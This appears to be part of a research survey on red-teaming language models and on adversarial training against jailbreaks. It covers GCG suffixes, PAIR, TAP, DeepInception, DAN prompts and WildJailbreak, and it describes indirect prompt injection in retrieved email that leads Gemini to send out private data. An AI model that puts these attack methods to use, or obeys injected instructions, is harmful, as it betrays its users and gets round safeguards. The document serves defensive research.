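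The selection steps in WildTeaming probably favoured readable attacks. An attack was kept only if OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt or the answer and a 7-billion-parameter model responded harmfully. A ciphered request could easily fail both tests, because the tool may not recognize the subject and a small model may be unable to decode the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly advise against testing small models with advanced encodings that the models can't understand. A suffix optimized against a different model might also be dropped because it doesn't work on this one.

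Forums have a different bias, because people with a good jailbreak have reasons to keep it private. Shen and colleagues found that 79% of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, while 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. One group of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. The delay seems to have been deliberate, since users asked others in comments not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

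The attacks seen in a competition depend on who enters and what the rules allow. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack an Italian 7-billion-parameter model. Impersonation or fiction appeared in 51% of the 1,364 conversations, and encoding or obfuscation in 10%. Only 51 conversations relied mainly on triggers that an optimizer had found. The students had no time or resources to run an optimizer, but the rules let them reuse published triggers. These had the highest success rate of any category, at 23.5%, compared with 15.1% for impersonation and fiction. With only 12 successes in 51 attempts, however, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%. The low number of optimized triggers reflects what students could do in two hours, so it doesn't show how often a determined attacker would choose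 them.

Frequency is also a poor guide to harm. If attackers of type k make $n_k$ attempts, succeed at a rate $s_k$ and cause harm $h_k$ with each success, the total expected harm is

$$H=\sum_k n_k\,s_k\,h_k$$

Suppose casual users make 10,000 attempts, 2% succeed, and each success causes one unit of harm, for 200 units. Suppose skilled attackers make 10 attempts, half succeed, and each success causes 100 units, for 500 units. The skilled attackers account for 0.1% of the attempts and 71% of the harm. A developer who sampled training prompts in proportion to traffic would include almost none of the skilled attackers' prompts.

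### Fluent prompts that users would not write

Machine-written prompts can be easy to read and still differ from what people send. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured part of this difference with a score they call fidelity. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on users' prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had chosen to share. The fitted model assigns high probability to text that resembles those prompts. They then compared its perplexity on the real prompts, PPL_D, with its perplexity on the prompts generated for each of P = 14 safety policies, PPL_p:

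$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}_{D}}{\mathrm{PPL}_{p}}$$

If the real prompts have a perplexity of 20 and the generated ones 42, fidelity is about 0.48. The table shows results for the attacker model Gemma 3 27B against Llama-3.1-8B. The number of topics is the average count of distinct subjects among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. To raise fidelity, the researchers trained the attacker on pairs of successful prompts to prefer the one with the lower perplexity under the fitted model.

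| Attacker model | Average ASR | Topics | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Fine-tuned for success | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned for success, with 500 fidelity pairs per policy | 53.5% | 174 | 0.520 |
| Fine-tuned for success, with 1,000 fidelity pairs per policy | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Fine-tuned for success, diversity and fidelity | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

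All of these attackers write readable prompts, but under the fitted model their text scored roughly twice as surprising as real users' prompts. Training the attackers only for success made their prompts less like users' text, and restoring the resemblance lowered the attack success rate by a few percentage points.

Fidelity is an imperfect measure of realism. Because it depends only on perplexity, a set of short, bland prompts could score above 1, which would rate it as more typical of users than their own prompts. The reference set is also mostly ordinary conversations, so a high score indicates resemblance to everyday requests rather than to attacks, and a real "Do Anything Now" prompt might score poorly. A developer could fit the small model to logged attacks instead, but any bias in the log would then affect the score.

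Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues suggest prioritizing diversity over fidelity when choosing data for safety fine-tuning, and prioritizing fidelity when estimating how often a deployed product will give its users harmful answers.

High success rates don't show that prompts are realistic either. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker model descriptions of invented people and had it write harmful prompts from their points of view. The hardest 820 prompts succeeded on 82% of attempts against GPT-4o and 44% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four sets that the researchers classed as human red-teaming succeeded at most 3.1% of the time against GPT-4o and 0.8% against Claude. But Diao and colleagues had selected their own prompts for predicted success against six smaller models, and they attribute the human sets' low rates to the simplicity of those prompts. The comparison shows that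 elaborate, filtered prompts succeed more often than simple ones, but it doesn't test whether any attacker would write them.

### Matching observed attacks or preparing for others

One reason to match observed attacks is that WildTeaming found about a third as many tactics per prompt in existing safety data as in users' own jailbreaks. The researchers used the tactics they mined from user jailbreaks to build a public training set, WildJailbreak, so developers can now get realistic material without running a new search.

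Realistic attacks are harder to refuse without also refusing the harmless requests they resemble, though. Shen and colleagues found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts about games and characters. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that the capture-the-flag questions would have been harmless if a real contestant had asked them. To limit over-refusal, WildJailbreak includes harmless prompts framed like jailbreaks. Gibberish suffixes probably carry less risk of over-refusal, since ordinary users have no reason to add them.

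One argument for training on unrealistic attacks is that suffixes can transfer between models. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025) optimized GCG suffixes on Llama-2-7B-chat, where the attack succeeded on 9% of requests. They report that the same prompts succeeded on 15.5% against GPT-3.5 and 17% against GPT-4. Human-written jailbreaks from Reddit and a jailbreak website succeeded on 2% and 4%. The GPT-3.5 figure is doubtful because the paper also lists a rate of 0.5% for GCG on that model. Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues report lower rates for GCG on newer models, 12.5% on GPT-4o and 3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR's fluent prompts did much better on GPT-4o, at 39%, but no better on Claude.

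Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make optimized attacks more practical because an attacker can run GCG on a private copy and paste the result into a product built on the same model. Attackers do use open-weight models, but they may not need adversarial prompts to get what they want from them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that malware from a Russian government-backed group was querying Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The malware sent plain-language prompts requesting commands to copy a victim's documents, and the model supplied them.

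Developers also have to prepare for attackers who automate their work. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes boundary point jailbreaking, a technique from the UK AI Security Institute that automatically searches for repeatable ways around a model's safeguards. OpenAI used the findings to patch its systems before it had any such attack from criminals to report. Google Threat Intelligence Group has since seen the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse software vulnerabilities, so some serious attackers already automate their work.

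Automated attackers can also build on users' tactics. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, took 13,311 tactics from WildTeaming and had an attacker model combine them with harmful requests. Random combinations succeeded in 8.8% of 10,000 attempts against Llama-3-70B. The success rate was 45% when a small neural network learned from each result which combinations to try next. Against Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 25% to 57%. A developer who trains only on random mixtures of logged tactics is preparing for weaker attacks than an adaptive attacker could build from the same list.

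## What does a model learn from refusing gibberish suffixes?

A model that learns to refuse gibberish suffixes also resists suffixes that weren't in its training data, including longer ones and ones from other optimizers. It gains much less protection from attacks that rewrite the request in fluent language. Most of the evidence comes from R2D2 (2024) and two 2025 studies, one of suffix length and one of model size.

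### How R2D2 works

A full GCG search is too slow to run at every training step. In R2D2, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 test cases for the whole run and improved them a little at a time. Each test case is a harmful request with a suffix, together with the affirmative opening that the suffix should produce. An iteration has four steps:

1. Draw eight test cases from the pool at random.
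2. Run GCG on each suffix for five steps against the current model.
3. Compute the away loss on the harmful opening, the toward loss on a fixed refusal, and the utility loss on ordinary conversations.
4. Update the model's parameters to lower the sum of the three losses.

Every 50 updates, the algorithm resets 20% of the pool, or 36 test cases, to keep the suffixes varied. The full run has 500 updates.

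The persistent pool saves compute because each update changes the model only slightly, so five steps can be enough to make a suffix that worked on the previous version work again. The R2D2 run refreshes 4,000 test cases. Full searches at 20 minutes each would take about 1,333 GPU-hours, while the whole run took 128.

Even with this saving, the search dominates the cost. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gives the number of forward passes that the search needs in each iteration as

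$$b_{\text{adv}}\,(B_{\text{GCG}}+1)\,I_A$$

where $b_{\text{adv}}$ is the number of test cases drawn, $B_{\text{GCG}}$ the number of candidates GCG tests at each step, and $I_A$ the number of steps. With eight test cases, five steps and GCG's usual 512 candidates, the search takes 20,520 forward passes. The away and toward losses take 16. With 500 steps per search, the number would rise to about 2 million.

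Dékány and colleagues listed 2,000 updates for R2D2 in their cost comparison, which makes each update cost about three times as much as an update on paraphrases. If the run had 500 updates, as Mazeika and colleagues report, each one cost about 13 times as much.

### R2D2's results on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2 and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, an ordinary chat model built from the same base. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had been among the most resistant open models. Every text attack they tested succeeded less often against the R2D2 model than against Zephyr. The table shows some of the full results, whose GCG figures differ slightly from those in the paper's text.

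| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 66% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN (Liu's) | 75.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% | 4.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

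In stochastic few-shot, an attacker model writes new prompts after seeing examples of earlier ones that came close to working. Stochastic few-shot, PAIR and TAP differ most from GCG, and R2D2 reduced their success much less than GCG's. By contrast, Llama 2, which Meta trained against several rounds of human red-teaming, resists fluent attacks well but is more vulnerable than R2D2 to GCG. The two models differ in many other ways, so the attacks used in their training may not be the only cause of this contrast.

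Zephyr is a weak baseline because its developers did not train it to avoid harmful answers. It complied with about two-thirds of plain harmful requests, so some of R2D2's improvement comes from learning to refuse them at all.

R2D2 learned more than the particular suffixes in its pool, since GCG could no longer reach a low loss when it optimized new suffixes against the finished model. The model also seems to have learned to treat the suffix itself as a reason to refuse. Without a suffix, it complied with 48% of HarmBench's contextual requests, which refer to a passage supplied with them. It complied with 21% when they had a GCG suffix optimized against R2D2, and with none when the suffix was optimized on Llama 2 and Vicuna models. Part of the drop could come from incoherent answers, because the ASR counts both these and refusals as failed attacks.

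Treating gibberish as a sign of harm works well against GCG, but it could also make a model refuse a harmless question followed by a fragment of code. Mazeika and colleagues checked general ability with MT-Bench, which tests conversation and knowledge. R2D2 scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct scored 6.5. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, which later researchers examined.

### Training on short suffixes

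Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short adversarial suffixes can help a model resist much longer ones, even though longer suffixes give an attacker more tokens to optimize. According to their theory, resisting suffixes of length M requires training suffixes with a length on the order of √M.

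They proved the result for a linear transformer, a simplified model with a single attention layer, on a regression task. The model sees N worked examples, each pairing a list of d numbers with an answer, and has to predict the answer for a new list. The attacker adds M more examples and may change the numbers in each by a limited amount. These examples stand in for the tokens of a suffix. After adversarial training with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's error under an attack with $M_{\text{test}}$ of them is at most

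$$\mathcal{O}(d)+\mathcal{O}\Big(\frac{d^2}{N}\Big)+\mathcal{O}\Big(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\Big)$$

Only the last term depends on the attack's length. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the numerator grows by a factor of 16. Doubling the training length also multiplies the denominator by 16, so the bound stays the same. The necessary training length therefore grows with the square root of the attack length. For an attack of 120 tokens, the square root is about 11, so the necessary training length is 11 times some constant. The theory doesn't give the constant for a real language model. If training on 20-token suffixes were just enough to defend against 120-token attacks, the constant would be about 1.8, and a 480-token attack would require training on 40-token suffixes.

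The proof gives only an upper limit on the error, so the true error may follow a different pattern. It also assumes that the suffix isn't much longer than the original prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore tested the idea on five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on GCG suffixes of six lengths, from 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked it with suffixes of eight lengths, from 5 to 120 tokens. The training loss had toward and utility terms but no away term.

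For GCG attacks, the attack success rate rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Here $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the attack suffix and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the suffixes used in training. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. These results support training on short suffixes more than they support the exact square root, because other formulas that rise with attack length and fall with training length would probably also correlate with the success rate.

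Using shorter suffixes saves a moderate amount of training time. Training Vicuna-7B took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes, about a third less than the 20.4 hours it took with 50-token ones. Each extra token added roughly 13 minutes. If that rate held, 120-token suffixes would take about 36 hours, compared with 11.5 hours for 11-token ones. Much of the time doesn't depend on suffix length, since even five-token suffixes took 10.2 hours.

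The protection also extended to other suffix attacks, though less evenly. Fu and colleagues tested BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token from words to which a language model assigns high probability, and GCQ, another token-level optimizer. Training length and attack length predicted the success of these attacks in only some models. On Llama-3-8B, the correlation for GCQ was zero. Where there was no correlation, training still kept the ASR at or below 50%. After training, AmpleGCG's gibberish and the readable suffixes from Zhu's AutoDAN almost never worked on most of the models, so what a model learns to refuse can include fluent suffixes.

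### Compute, model size and unfamiliar suffixes

The R2D2 and suffix-length experiments used models of similar size, while *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Its adversarial training experiments used only classifiers, with up to about 12 billion parameters, on tasks such as detecting spam. An attack succeeded if it made the model misclassify an input it had classified correctly, so the models were not learning to refuse anything. Using classifiers made it possible to compare models across this range of sizes, because even very small models can detect spam but only the larger ones can reliably refuse harmful requests.

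In each round of training, Howe and colleagues used GCG to attack 200 examples with 10-token suffixes and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data, favouring recent attacks and those with high loss. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

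Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute in total because each example took more compute to attack and to learn from. Before adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families.

Howe and colleagues also compared the compute that attackers and defenders need. For a model of fixed size, suppose a defender spends D on adversarial training and an attacker has to spend A to succeed on 2% of inputs. The relationship they measured has the form

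$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

If the exponent s were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, attackers gained more from extra compute than defenders did. But this advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that it could eventually shift to defenders if the trend continues. The exponent was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

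Training on GCG protected models of every size against BEAST, a weaker attack. It also protected large models when GCG's tokens appeared 90% of the way through the input instead of at the end, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. It did not reliably protect any model when the tokens came at the beginning. The tokens were still gibberish from the same optimizer, so the models had learned something that depended on where the gibberish appeared. Varying the gibberish's position during training might correct this.

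Howe and colleagues trained models on a weak attack, suffixes of random tokens, and then attacked them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but large models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models learn to notice any unexpected suffix, while large models need stronger attacks to improve. R2D2's behaviour on contextual requests suggests that a 7-billion-parameter chat model can also learn to treat a suffix as a warning sign.

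### Resisting suffixes without training on them

Training on gibberish suffixes may not be the best way to make a model resist them. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a version of R2D2 with two kinds of training on continuous attacks. One shifts the token embeddings, and the other, called latent adversarial training, shifts activations inside the model. The table shows GCG's success against models that classify film reviews and the computation per training step, in trillions of FLOPs.

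| Model | No defence | R2D2 | R2D2, computation | Latent training | Latent training, computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 3,750 | 2% | 167 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 331 | 10% | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 162 | 14% | 29 |

On Llama, latent training used about 1/22 as much computation as R2D2 and gave much better protection, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 95%, compared with 100% for R2D2. He and colleagues note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds, which would take more computation. Their results don't show how either method would affect a chat model's refusals.

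A model can learn to resist adversarial text by training on embedding perturbations that correspond to no text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the theory of linear transformers to this case. It proves an upper bound on the error under suffix attacks, which falls as training allows larger perturbations. Replacing a token also moves its embedding, so a model that tolerates large shifts in every direction should tolerate many replacements.

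### Which fluent attacks still work

Fu and colleagues also tested PAIR and DeepInception, two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception places the request inside nested fictional scenes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 requests for different training lengths.

| Attack and model | No training | 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna-7B | 84% | 53% | 48% | 42% | 55% |
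| PAIR, Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 20% | 17% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna-7B | 76% | 39% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on gibberish suffixes completely stopped DeepInception, a fluent attack. R2D2 was also much more resistant than Zephyr to handwritten jailbreaks and Liu's AutoDAN, which are fluent too. These attacks add text around a harmful request but leave its wording largely intact. PAIR, TAP and PAP rephrase the request, and they kept most of their success against R2D2. A model trained on GCG suffixes always sees the original request in plain words, so it may learn to recognize that request despite the surrounding text. It gets no practice at the separate skill of recognizing the same intention in new words.

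HarmBench has one clear exception to this pattern. In its zero-shot attack, an attacker model writes new prompts without feedback from the target model. These prompts don't repeat the request, yet their success rate fell from 60.0% against Zephyr to 7.2% against R2D2. They may have been blunt enough for ordinary refusal training to stop them.

Training on gibberish suffixes reduced PAIR's success, especially on Qwen, but the suffixes may not be the reason. Five-token suffixes produced most of the improvement, and longer ones added little. With only 100 test requests, most of the differences between suffix lengths could be due to chance. The improvement could come from training on harmful requests paired with refusals, with or without suffixes. Testing this would require training a second model on the same requests without suffixes, and neither Fu and colleagues nor Mazeika and colleagues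 report such a comparison. However, DeepInception's success on Vicuna fell steadily as the training suffixes grew to 20 tokens, so the suffixes probably taught that model something about resisting added text.

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) modifies neurons inside a model, without using gibberish training data, to make its refusals harder to remove. This defence also helped against GCG but gave no advantage against PAIR, which succeeded on 36.3% of requests. The paper proposes that GCG suppresses an internal signal associated with refusal, which the modified neurons partly restore, while PAIR changes the prompt's meaning so that the signal may not arise.

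Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack to get protection that generalizes. Fu and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year later, after finding that training on GCG alone gave uneven protection even against other suffix attacks.

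## What does a model learn from refusing fluent attacks?

A model fine-tuned on one attacker's fluent prompts learns to refuse nearly everything else that attacker writes. Its resistance to other attacks ranges from almost complete to almost nonexistent, and seems to depend on how varied the training prompts are, how many of them worked before training, and whether the data also contains harmless prompts written in the same style. The academic experiments date from 2023 to 2026, and most used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

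### Human red-team prompts

In 2023, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful prompts from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset. About one training example in five was a harmful prompt paired with a stock refusal. They then attacked the models with GCG suffixes, which the training data didn't contain. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers over a reference model's when both respond to ordinary instructions.

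| Model and training data | Success of plain harmful requests | Success with GCG suffixes | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, ordinary instructions only (Alpaca) | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| LLaMA, instructions and red-team prompts | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
| Alpaca, 500 more steps with red-team prompts | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

GCG succeeded on 95 to 96% of requests whether or not the training data included the red-team prompts. This is weak evidence that refusing fluent prompts doesn't protect a model from gibberish, because the training had barely taught the models to refuse anything. They still answered 89 to 94% of plain harmful requests, so a suffix had few refusals to overcome. The second Alpaca model refused 11% of plain requests, but only 5% when suffixes were attached.

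Jain and colleagues also tried adding an away term, which lowered the probability of the harmful answers recorded in the dataset. With the same share of harmful prompts, the model answered most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". When they reduced the share to 10% and then 5%, the model repeated a single token for almost every prompt. They considered the model unusable and reported no attack results for it. This may have happened because a plain logarithmic away term has no lower limit.

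### Prompts from a single attacker

Paulus and colleagues had much more success with AdvPrompter's suffixes. They used the attacker models they had trained against Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to write 2,000 adversarial prompts each, then fine-tuned each target model for one pass through the prompts written against it, with refusals as the desired answers. The table shows AdvPrompter's success on the 104 AdvBench requests held out for validation and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

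| Model | Success in one attempt, before and after | Success within six attempts, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 43.3%, 0.9% | 81.8%, 3.8% | 47.1%, 46.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.7%, 0.0% | 93.3%, 1.9% | 59.4%, 59.1% |

After training, six attempts per request jailbroke Mistral on only two of the 104 validation requests. These requests were new to the attacker, so Mistral had learned more than a list of 2,000 prompts. But the same attacker wrote both the training and test prompts. Mistral could have resisted the test prompts by recognizing features of that attacker's writing, such as the kinds of phrases it adds to a request, without getting any better at recognizing harmful requests disguised in other ways.

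Paulus and colleagues then trained the attacker further, this time against the fine-tuned models. Its success rate was roughly a third of what it had been against the original models. If that ratio held for Mistral, the retrained attacker would succeed in about 20% of single attempts, while the old one never did. Six independent attempts would then succeed on

$$1-(1-0.2)^6\approx 74\%$$

of requests. The true figure would probably be lower, because successes tend to concentrate on the same few requests. The fine-tuning did make the models harder to attack, but the near-zero rates applied only as long as the attacker stayed the same.

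Even those rates may be too low, because Paulus and colleagues' keyword check can miss harmful answers. In one of their examples, a model apologized and then explained how to build an app that collects personal data without consent, and the check counted the attack as a failure. Fine-tuning a model on stock apologies could make such answers more common.

MMLU also gives little information about over-refusal, since a model can answer exam questions well and still refuse harmless requests that resemble AdvPrompter's prompts. The fine-tuning set consisted of adversarial prompts and refusals, so nothing in it penalized refusing too much.

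In the abstract of the 2025 ICML version, Paulus and colleagues added tests of the attack on HarmBench and called training on the suffixes "a promising strategy" for robustness. The abstract doesn't mention testing the fine-tuned models against a held-out attack.

### WildJailbreak and harmless look-alikes

WildJailbreak, the training set that accompanies *WildTeaming at Scale*, is much larger and includes harmless prompts. It has 262,000 prompts with answers, of four types:

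- 50,050 plain harmful requests, which GPT-4 wrote across 13 categories of risk
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that mention sensitive subjects or contain alarming words
- 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts, made by having a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using two to seven tactics drawn at random from users' jailbreaks
- 78,706 adversarial harmless prompts, made the same way from the plain harmless requests

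Each adversarial harmful prompt is paired with the same refusal as the plain request it was rewritten from. Filters removed rewritten prompts that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful content.

The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general instructions and 50,000 examples of each type. They also trained other versions with some types left out. The table shows results on plain HarmBench requests, handwritten "Do Anything Now" (DAN) jailbreaks, and new adversarial prompts made with WildJailbreak's own method. The last two columns show how often the models refused harmless prompts.

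| Safety data | Plain harmful requests, ASR | DAN jailbreaks, ASR | WildJailbreak attacks, ASR | Harmless adversarial prompts refused | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Older public datasets | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| All four WildJailbreak types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
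| Adversarial only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and adversarial | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |

A model that learned to refuse disguised requests didn't reliably refuse plain ones. After training on adversarial harmful prompts alone, it answered 1.0% of WildJailbreak's attacks but 32.1% of plain harmful requests. A model trained on plain requests still answered more than half of WildJailbreak's attacks.

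Without harmless adversarial prompts in their fine-tuning data, the models refused more than half of the harmless prompts worded like jailbreaks, so they seem to have learned to refuse a style of writing. Adding such prompts reduced these refusals to 2.8%. Surprisingly, it also reduced the success rate of DAN jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the added examples contained no refusals.

DAN jailbreaks succeeded on 36.7% of attempts against the harmful-only model and 16.0% against the adversarial-only model. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because each model had 100,000 safety examples if each type kept its 50,000. A likely explanation is that when harmful and harmless prompts share a style, the style no longer predicts the right answer. The model then has to learn to recognize the request itself, which helps when a request is disguised in a different way.

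XSTest didn't detect the over-refusal because its harmless requests are plain. The model trained only on adversarial harmful prompts refused 7.2% of them, slightly fewer than the model with no safety data. A developer who checked only XSTest would have missed that this model refused most harmless role-plays and hypothetical scenarios. The same could be true of the models that Paulus and colleagues fine-tuned.

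To measure the effect of the amount of data, the researchers combined both kinds of error into one score:

$$\text{satisfactory rate}=\frac{(1-\text{ASR on harmful prompts})+(1-\text{refusal rate on harmless prompts})}{2}$$

On WildJailbreak's own prompts, where a model that refuses everything scores 50%, the model trained on all four types scored 98.4% and the harmful-only model 72.7%. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general instructions improved safety considerably, but scores above 95% required up to 60,000 examples. The safety data did little harm to general ability. Compared with the model trained without it, the model trained on all four types scored 1.3 percentage points lower on AlpacaEval and slightly higher on MT-Bench.

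WildJailbreak's own attacks succeed 1.7% of the time and DAN jailbreaks 14.0%, which is the usual gap between the attacker used in training and another one. DAN jailbreaks aren't completely unfamiliar either, because the chat logs that supplied WildJailbreak's tactics probably contain some. The main tests used fixed prompts, with no optimizer or attacker model searching for weaknesses in the finished models, so they can't show whether the training protects against GCG or against an attacker that adapts.

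### Testing attackers against each other

A more direct test of how far protection extends is to fine-tune a separate model on each attacker's prompts, then attack every model with every attacker. Lee and colleagues did this with Gemma-2b-it and six ways of generating prompts. They trained each model on 1,024 prompts from one method, paired with refusals that Gemma wrote when instructed to refuse. The model trained on prompts from the full GFlowNet method resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best. None of the other five models withstood that method's prompts. Scores on six general benchmarks changed little.

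The first of these results is weaker than it sounds, because most of the competing attack methods were poor. One reinforcement-learning method had a 0% success rate against Gemma even before any fine-tuning, so every model resisted it. Another, REINFORCE, succeeded 98% of the time but kept generating almost the same prompt. Training on its 1,024 prompts was close to training on one prompt 1,024 times, and a model could defend against it by refusing that one prompt. The second result is more informative, because the full GFlowNet method had an 85% success rate and generated varied prompts.

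Many of these prompts are also short, undisguised requests, such as one for a plan to disrupt a pharmacy's work. Refusing them may teach a model to recognize a wider range of harmful subjects, which is a different skill from recognizing a harmful request disguised by a role-play or a pretext.

Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with stronger attackers and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target model. They compared attackers including Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming, which repeatedly mutates prompts to fill a grid of preset topics and attack styles. For each attacker, they fine-tuned a copy of the target model on the attacker's prompts, each paired with the same refusal. The table gives averages over three trials. To count distinct attacks, they tested 1,024 prompts from each attacker on the original model, grouped the successful prompts by similarity, and counted the groups.

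| Source of training prompts | Distinct attacks | ASR of the same attacker | ASR of the original GFlowNet attacker | ASR of the Stable-GFlowNet attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33.0 | 1.8% | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75.3 | 0.3% | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Original GFlowNet | 17.7 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134.0 | 0.8% | 0.03% | 0.8% |

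Every model resisted the attacker whose prompts it had trained on, with attack success rates below 5%. Those rates did not predict how well a model would resist Stable-GFlowNet. The model trained on Jailbreak-R1's prompts had the lowest attack success rate against its own attacker, at 0.3%, but 56.3% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts broke it. The model trained on the original GFlowNet's prompts had the highest rate against its own attacker but was the most resistant of the three to Stable-GFlowNet.

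Training on one attacker's prompts also gave uneven protection against the other. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded with 22.5% of its prompts against the model trained on the older GFlowNet's prompts, while the older GFlowNet succeeded with only 0.03% against the model trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. One would expect this if the newer attacker found nearly all the weaknesses the older one did, plus many others.

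Kwon and colleagues added the same two collections of harmful requests to each training set. These shared examples can't account for much of the protection against Stable-GFlowNet, because its success rate fell by only nine percentage points when the rest of the data came from Rainbow Teaming. Some results varied widely between trials. The 64.1% in the table has a standard deviation of 29 points, compared with 8 points for the 22.5%.

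Two features of the experiment could make Stable-GFlowNet's training data look better than it is. The main results don't include a test on harmless requests, so over-refusal could explain some of the low attack success rates. The attackers also seem to have trained only against the original model. When Paulus and colleagues retrained AdvPrompter against the fine-tuned models, it recovered a third of its success, so Stable-GFlowNet's 0.8% success rate against a model fine-tuned on its own data might also rise with retraining.

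### Adversarial fine-tuning at Google

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes how Google DeepMind researchers attacked Gemini 2.0 with several automated methods, including TAP, and used what they learned to fine-tune Gemini 2.5. Each attack hides an instruction in an email or other retrieved material, and it succeeds only if the model calls a function that would send the user's private information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the private information or the earlier conversation, so it optimizes the instruction on invented examples, and the instruction is then judged by its success on unseen ones.

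Unlike ordinary refusal training, this training has to teach the model to notice that an instruction came from the retrieved material, ignore it, and carry on with the user's task. The model can't identify the attack by its subject, because a request to forward an email is legitimate when the user makes it. The Google researchers point out that even a model that never produced harmful content could obey an instruction in retrieved material.

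Researchers found that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably reducing its performance on other tasks. They also concluded that it improves resistance mainly to known attacks and isn't enough alone, because nobody can list every possible attack. Many defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. They therefore recommend testing each defence with attacks adapted to it, and combining training with protections elsewhere in the system.

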